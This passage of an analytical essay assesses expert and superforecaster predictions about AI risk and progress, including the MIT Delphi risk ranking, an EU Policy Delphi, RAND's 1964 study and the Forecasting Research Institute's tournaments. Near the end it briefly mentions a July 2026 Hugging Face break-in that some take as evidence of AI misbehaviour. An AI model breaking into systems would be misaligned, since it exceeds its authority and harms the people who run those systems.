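If 18 risks at 10 per cent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Adding the other six, at 5 per cent each, would raise it to 89 per cent.

But the risks are not independent. At the other extreme, the less likely catastrophes would happen only if the most likely one did, and the chance of at least one would be 21.5 per cent, the highest single figure. For the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, the chance of at least one is 46 per cent if they are independent and 12 per cent if they overlap completely.

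The true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI development goes badly wrong before 2030. If it does, each of the 18 risks independently has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them causes one. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall, as in the study, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20 per cent.

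Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading the figures as implying a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about the risks jointly and the risks are probably correlated. They could have put this warning in the abstract, where a reader who sees "18 of 24" is likely to add the probabilities together.

The categories overlap, which makes strong correlation between their ratings likely. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed two million people, the disaster would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. It might also count under governance failure and competitive dynamics if a rushed developer had released the model under weak rules. One expert raised ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that quite severe harms in other categories could be traced back to it. Another called the interaction of many AI agents more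 a catalyst for other risks than a risk of its own. According to the supplement, the team chose the taxonomy partly because its categories were designed not to overlap, but Slattery and colleagues write that they do, and a footnote in the Delphi study says the same.

### What counted as a catastrophe

Losses of $100 billion over five years were enough to count as catastrophic, even without mass death. The researchers had raised this threshold from $10 billion during testing because some risks already cost more than that every year.

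Several of the printed comments treat the threshold as $20 billion a year and say that the world has already passed it, through scams or cyberattacks. The comments on the fraud category are the most plausible. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud in the United States totals $6.3 billion a year. Even without growth, that would come to about $32 billion over five years, nearly a third of the $100 billion threshold from one country. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion even in a future that was good for society overall. Others asked whether to count all the damage in which AI plays a part or only the damage that would not have happened without it, which the scale did not specify.

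A few people with such readings can shift an average considerably. Suppose five of the 71 experts on false information thought the threshold had already been passed and put the probability of catastrophe at 100 per cent instead of 10. That would raise the panel's mean by more than six points, about half of the reported 12.8 per cent. Dalkey's original method used medians, which a handful of high answers hardly affect. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, while their median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial". Rankings based on median probabilities might be much less alarming.

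The researchers add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. They also note that other forecasts are within a factor of ten of theirs, which is a loose test for a claim about 10 per cent.

### AI welfare

The scale had no place for harm to an AI system, so the researchers told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found hard. Some rated the danger that AI systems might suffer. Others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems can suffer. One expert thought this mistaken belief would almost certainly lead to bad decisions, and saw current systems as very probably incapable of welfare.

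Saeri and colleagues were right to leave AI welfare out of their main figures, given what the answers meant, and they ask readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Separating the two questions before the survey would have been better, since 48 people had said they knew the subject. AI welfare still counts as one of the 24 risks in the headline results.

### How far opinions moved

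A Delphi study depends on experts changing their minds for good reasons, but Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds. They have published the data, so anyone could calculate this.

The published comments are only a selection, but nearly all the experts who describe revising a rating in them raised it. One moved schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable to failures among interacting AI agents after reading what others had written. Another raised the vulnerability of developers after considering that the EU might fine them over false information. Some declined to change their ratings, including one who wrote that it "may not be consensus" but that every kind of organisation was at least highly vulnerable to false information.

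The printed comments are a selection, and most of the revisions concern vulnerability and responsibility, not the chance of catastrophe. But if ratings rose across the whole panel, it would matter whether people had met new evidence or had only read many worried comments. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment favours the first explanation for groups that exchange reasons, though its questions had checkable answers.

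### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel judged users of AI, and people affected by it who may never use it, to be the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for almost every risk. It gave both groups at most moderate responsibility for dealing with the risks and placed responsibility mainly on developers of general-purpose models and on "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies), with medians of 4 or 5. It rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

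Experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Answers within one point of the median could be 2, 3 or 4 in the middle of the scale but only 4 or 5 at the top, so the threshold did not create this pattern.

Experts gave better arguments about the finding on responsibility than about the finding on severity. One kept rating governments as minimally responsible for fraud, comparing them to judges, who must hold criminals to account but are not responsible for the crimes. Another argued that holding a knife maker more responsible than the attacker would leave everyone with blunt knives without stopping the attacks. A third would not blame a chatbot's maker for lost call-centre jobs, just as they would not blame solar panel makers for lost coal-mining jobs, and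 thought the employer who adopts the chatbot should look after the workers.

These experts were partly answering a different question from the others. The survey defined responsibility as a mix of who ought to act, who can act and who causes the harm, but asked for a single rating. A regulator would rate high on the duty to act and low on causing the harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the three, and that disagreement over responsibility is largely about values, which better evidence will not settle.

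They see the gap between who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them as a case of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others bear the harm. They call for regulation, liability, compulsory insurance or transparency rules to close it. Such a gap is normal in itself, since plane passengers are also more exposed to a crash than engineers are. They argue that AI lacks the enforced standards that make the gap tolerable in aviation. This argument is based more on economics than on the survey, which did not ask about the remedies.

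### Who has used the list and the ranking

Slattery and colleagues hope the repository will be used by auditors, company managers and regulators who need to define words like "harm", among others. Neither they nor Saeri and colleagues name a government or standards body that has adopted the taxonomy or the ranking. The Delphi study is the best-documented use of the taxonomy.

So far, governments have influenced the list more clearly than it has influenced them, though its creators now offer it to officials. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) describes 13 documents added that December, some of them government reports. The people involved also overlap. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the repository, co-wrote the first full *International AI Safety Report* and is a named author of the Delphi study.

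The ranking is six months old and has mostly reached business and trade readers. MIT Sloan presented it to managers as a way to sort a confusing set of risks. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* led with the dangers and called the 18-of-24 result the study's most quoted finding. The project's website has charts meant to help organisations understand their role. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Responsibility* page on that site, longer bars mean stronger agreement among experts, but in the paper the bars show the median rating and bold labels mark agreement. A company that relied on the website's explanation could mistake a high rating for consensus.

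### A Policy Delphi on European rules

In Demos Helsinki's study, Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to ask what would keep EU regulation of AI useful as the technology changed. They did not aim to rank AI's dangers.

Of the 203 people invited in April 2024, when the AI Act was almost law, 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both. Participants included academics, think-tank and campaign staff, and officials from the Commission and the European Parliament. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

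The first questionnaire had 18 items. In eight of them, the panel rated how probable and how desirable a possible future development was, such as the EU setting up citizen panels on AI. The second questionnaire had 12 items on specific policies. Every question had space for panelists to explain their answers.

The organisers departed from Turoff's design by not giving the panel detailed results from the first round and by letting seven new people join for the second. Panellists therefore could not reconsider their answers after weighing others' arguments, which was the purpose of Turoff's later phases, so the study is closer to two linked surveys than to a debate. Ojanen and colleagues explain that they wanted as many viewpoints as possible and had too much text to send back.

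Their scales also included the neutral midpoint that Turoff had deliberately left out, and they measured consensus by combining neighbouring answers. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years, they found "high" consensus for "neutral to unlikely", at 82 per cent, though half of those people had answered "neutral".

The list of options shaped the results as much here as in the MIT study. Asked to pick up to three main risks of AI for democratic societies, 12 of the 22 respondents chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and electoral manipulation, nine chose discrimination, and five chose the safety of advanced systems. The MIT panel ranked weapons first and power centralisation second, but the Finnish list of eight options did not include weapons.

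### Desirable but unlikely

The main result of the first round was that the policies the panel wanted most were often the ones it considered least likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments, leaving gaps in regulation | 81% | None |
| The world will have robust global governance of AI by 2030 | About 28% | 86% |
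| The EU's rules will drive companies and skilled workers elsewhere | About 19% | 5% |

They found the same gap for citizen panels and other forms of public participation. They think talk of an "AI race" helps cause the gap by making the better options look like ways to lose it.

Part of the gap probably comes from the wording. Few people would oppose "robust" global governance, but few would expect it, and a statement worded this way would show a gap on almost any subject. The researchers recall a remark attributed to Jean-Claude Juncker, a former Commission president, that politicians know what to do but not how to get re-elected afterwards.

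Ojanen and colleagues also asked whether an option was probable, where Turoff had asked whether it was feasible, but they sometimes write as if the answers showed what was feasible. For example, citizen panels on AI are easy to organise. If experts think the EU will not hold them, the obstacle is that officials do not want them enough, which calls for a different response from a technical difficulty.

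The panel may not have wanted citizen participation very much. Several members praised it in their comments, but it came last when they had to rank priorities for AI governance, behind items such as transparency and the testing of advanced models. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility explain this. It is equally possible that people rate a worthy idea highly when they don't have to weigh it against others.

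The Delphi panel considered the United Nations a much weaker forum for cooperation than standards bodies or agreements among smaller groups of countries. Since then, the UN has set up its scientific panel and held its first Global Dialogue. Neither can bind governments, so the broader forecast that robust global governance would not emerge still looks sound.

### Enforcement and the wording of the law

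In the second round, 18 people rated six ways of keeping the AI Act up to date. The averages are out of 5.

| Factor | Average importance | "Very important" |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities | 4.4 | 67% |
| Updating the Act through secondary legislation | 3.9 | 28% |
| A definition of AI that is neutral between technologies | 3.6 | 33% |
| The risk-based approach | 3.6 | 17% |
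| Writing standards with industry | 3.6 | 22% |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under supervision | 3.4 | 11% |

From this, and from the written comments, Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the future of AI regulation in Europe will depend more on enforcement than on the scope or technical details of the law. The claim is plausible, but it rests on few respondents, and the gap between 67 and 33 per cent is only six people. Some of the officials they invited worked in the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so a few respondents may have been rating the importance of their own department's budget. Adequate resources are also hard to oppose, so a fairer test would have asked people to choose between more inspectors and a better-drafted law.

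Later events partly support them. The Act's high-risk rules were postponed partly because national authorities were unprepared, and changing the definition of AI would not have helped with that. Eighty per cent of the panel also opposed relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, and some large developers later stayed out of the voluntary code for general-purpose models.

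Other events suggest the opposite. More inspectors could not have substituted for the new ban on sexual deepfakes, or removed the testing exemption that left the Hugging Face intrusion in a legal grey area. The EU also made its largest changes by passing a new law, while the panel had favoured secondary legislation, which is quicker.

The panel's view is hardest to defend on standards. The panel ranked writing them with industry fifth out of six, but the standards were late, which was the other reason for the postponement.

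Ojanen and colleagues make their own comparison with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. They fear it will take away some of the tools that authorities need to enforce the AI Act. They draw on a finding by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo that EU telecommunications law had coped with new technology, but legislators' commitment to applying it flexibly had weakened over the years. On this view, a law's survival depends on continued political support.

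The postponement fits that account only in part, because the Act's wording contributed to the delays behind it. A requirement for an "appropriate level" of accuracy will not go out of date when the technology changes, but authorities cannot easily enforce it until someone specifies the level. The panel rated wording and enforcement as separate factors, but the Act's general wording created much of the work that had to be done before enforcement.

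## How expert forecasts about AI have compared with events

The MIT panel's estimates of catastrophe run to 2030, so nobody can score them yet, and the crime rankings from the University College London workshop contained no dates or probabilities to score. Other expert forecasts about AI have come due, and their record matters because people who write policy quote expert probabilities, often without checking how earlier ones turned out. In the 1960s, experts predicted intelligent machines decades too early. In the 2020s, most experts underestimated progress, and the forecasters with the best general records were furthest off.

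### RAND's forecasts of 1964

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made the Delphi method widely known. They asked 82 people what the next fifty years would bring. Just over half worked for RAND or advised it, and the rest included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war, and weapons, and each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For most developments, the experts estimated the year by which each had an even chance of happening.

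| Development | Median year (middle half of the answers) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Before 1979 | Good general translators arrived in the 2010s |
| Automatic decisions widely used in management and national planning | 1979 (1977 to 1997) | Software makes many routine decisions, but people still do the planning |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984 to 2000) | Language models began to do well on such tests in the 2020s |
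| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (1985 to 2600) | Experimental implants only |

Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's review of its own forecasts, counts automatic translators among the predictions that came true. They arrived more than thirty years later than the panel expected. The panel was right about the event but wrong about the date, which a government needs when planning for a technology. Bauman also notes that the population grew faster than forecast. The population panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100, and the world had 7.8 billion in 2020.

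The IQ question is the most instructive because the panel became more confident and less accurate between rounds. The organisers had first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and then, after widely scattered answers, asked about IQ tests instead. In the third round the median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the fourth round the organisers explained that the machine only had to respond to printed questions. The median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984 to 2000. The 2020s fall mostly within the third-round range but entirely outside the fourth-round one. Clearer wording may explain some of the narrowing.

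Opinions converged throughout the study. When the organisers repeated a question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank by about three-eighths. Gordon and Helmer attached little importance to this. They admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that relying on medians counted against the "far-out predictor", who might turn out to be right. They thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. They also warned that a study like theirs could not foresee unexpected breakthroughs.

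The war panel put the chance of another major war at 10 per cent within ten years and 20 per cent within 25. No such war occurred, but that is not enough to judge whether 20 per cent was a good estimate, since peace was also compatible with an estimate of 2 or 50 per cent. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI have the same problem.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, ran a much more elaborate exercise from June to October 2022. Its aim was to find out whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether skill at short-term forecasting is associated with a particular view of long-term risk.

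The 169 participants were 89 experts in fields such as AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over months or a few years. Tetlock identified the first superforecasters in earlier contests, where some amateurs kept beating everyone else.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They answered 172 questions, some due within two or three years and others reaching to 2100.

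It is easy to pay people for accurate forecasts when a question resolves soon, but impossible when the question is about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. For the distant questions, they also rewarded participants who correctly predicted other participants' answers, on the theory that careful people guessing one another's considered opinions will tend to settle on the best-supported one. However, this method gives people no reward for reporting an unusual view, even if they hold it for good reasons.

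The median expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on long-term risks. Months of paid debate hardly changed either group's estimates.

The institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 participants who disagreed more sharply. Those worried about AI, all experts, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Both groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. They agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would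 do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent.

### How the short-term questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
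|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median expert had predicted this would happen in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035.

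The results favour the experts, though by less than it may appear from the table. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should, after each event that happened, shift trust towards the group that thought it more likely, in the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is almost four to one for the olympiad, and multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour. But multiplying them treats the four results as independent, and all of them came from the same rapid improvement in language models. Counted as one result, they favour the experts by between two and four to one.

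In 2021, paid professional forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind underestimated the best score AI would achieve on the MATH test a year later. *AI forecasting one year in* gives their estimate as 12.7 per cent. The actual figure was about 50 per cent.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as Dalkey would have expected. The median probably beat the no-change formula, but not the trend formula.

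Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. On AI, the experts again expected faster change than the superforecasters but were closer to the truth. Their advantage there may come partly from a general optimism among specialists about their own subject.

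### Biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a panel on whether language models make biological attacks more likely. In 2025 it asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

The organisers then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached certain abilities. The specialists' median rose to 1.5 per cent a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, the original estimate comes to about 3 per cent and the higher one to about 14 per cent.

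Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025, before the study came out.

That does not confirm the estimate of 1.5 per cent. The specialists were wrong about when the condition would be met, and nobody has tested their view of what would follow. A model that answers questions about failed experiments may still be little help to someone who has never handled a virus. The study is most safely used as a record of what specialists thought would matter. They estimated that safeguards on AI models, combined with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent. A government could adopt both measures without settling whether the starting figure should be 1.5 per cent or half that.

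### The continuing panel

Forecasts from a one-off tournament quickly go out of date when the technology moves fast, so in 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel surveys the same people about once a month over three years. It began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Repeated surveys let the organisers see how opinions change and score each group's forecasts as outcomes become known.

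Some of the forecasts proved wrong within months. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including his own, with events.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
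| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes four times in five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

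Todd was more optimistic about AI's progress than most panel members on the first two questions, so most of the others were further off. The revenue comparison is inexact. Axios (October 2026), in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported", corrected a widely quoted figure of $70 billion to $50 billion, so the July total may also be too high. Even so, OpenAI's $50 billion and the $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September add up to $115 billion.

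Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, in Todd's judgement. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually arrived within six to eighteen. Events moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development that many readers had thought extreme. Even that scenario underestimated revenue, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026.

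The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misread percentages. If scores grow by doubling, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one much sooner than it seems.

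His scoring is limited because it relies on one person's selection of questions. Most are about what AI can do or how much it earns, and both rose quickly in this period. Anyone who habitually exaggerates would have looked accurate, which is a reason for caution about the company leaders' record. The forecasters also did well on things that change more slowly. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

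People also did better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual figure was 40.7. The respondents were close on several other tests and badly wrong only about Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated the score by 20 percentage points. Many had probably just seen the best FrontierMath score jump from 2 to 24 per cent, and so knew that the pace had changed. In August 2025, Todd still expected less by the end of 2026 than these respondents had expected a year earlier.

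The panel's fifth survey, published on 23 February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the institute's short summary left out nuances in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. By 20 August an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

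### Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or speed up sharply. This forecast is hard to score because it covers every outcome and so cannot be wrong. Progress plainly did not slow in the ten months that followed, but it is harder to say whether it sped up or only continued on the faster trend that began in 2024.

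Their figures for AI agents allow a firmer test. They reported that the length of programming tasks agents could complete rose from under ten minutes to half an hour in a year, roughly a threefold increase. At that rate, it would reach three hours in the autumn of 2027. According to Todd, AI passed three hours in April 2026, apparently on the same measure as the half-hour figure.

A reader who had extended the Report's trend would thus have been about a year and a half late. The trend included only systems that existed when it was published, and those released in the following weeks were much better. Officials who rely on such figures could easily ask for the newest measurements before each decision, because organisations such as METR and Epoch AI keep publishing them.

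### Estimates of rare catastrophes

These results are much weaker evidence about extinction risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3 per cent forecast implies a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction in the first ten years, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent implies 0.05 per cent. Surviving those ten years is almost equally likely under both forecasts, so it gives hardly any reason to prefer either.

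The tournament's organisers had hoped to get round this by checking whether the people who were right about the near future shared a view of the distant one. But accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of each of the long-term risks, and the most accurate quarter of participants included both worried and unworried people.

Technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones in earlier work cited by *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forecasts that used quantitative information were more accurate than those made by other methods, but estimates of extinction from AI have few relevant quantities to draw on.

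Faster progress should still change some estimates. The chance of extinction from AI is the chance that extremely capable AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of arrival by a 0.76 per cent chance of extinction after arrival. If the events of 2025 and 2026 convinced that person that such AI was certain to arrive this century, the estimate would double to 0.76 per cent, about a quarter of the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable systems would do, and scores on mathematics tests do not bear on that. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more direct evidence, but people who expected such behaviour and people who blame poor security both think it supports them.

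### Superforecasters or specialists

One argument for trusting superforecasters on extinction is that specialists in AI risk usually chose the subject because it worried them, a selection problem that also affected the MIT panel. Specialists also tend to expect dramatic change, as the climate experts did with hydrogen. Superforecasters' careers do not depend on the answer, and they have practice distinguishing a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent one. Most predicted disasters never happen, so people who start from that fact have usually been right.

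The habit of assuming little change is also the best argument against relying on superforecasters. They earned their reputation on questions where that assumption is usually safe, and a forecaster can do very well with it for years before meeting an exception. AI in the 2020s was one. Specialists who knew how fast models had been improving assigned more than twice the probability to the outcomes that occurred as superforecasters did. Extinction from a new technology has no past cases to count, so experience with elections and wars may be a poor guide to it.

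For AI progress over the next year or two, specialists' record justifies giving their forecasts more weight than superforecasters', and simply extending the latest trend is a good check on both. Neither group has a record of forecasting extinction. A policy document that quotes only the specialists' 3 per cent or only the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent therefore takes a side in a dispute the participants could not settle. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement and produce a number that neither group believes. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute defended publishing both groups' numbers even though both may be wrong. Karger argued that without a shared set of figures, people in a policy debate cannot tell how far apart they are.

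The next large batch of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.
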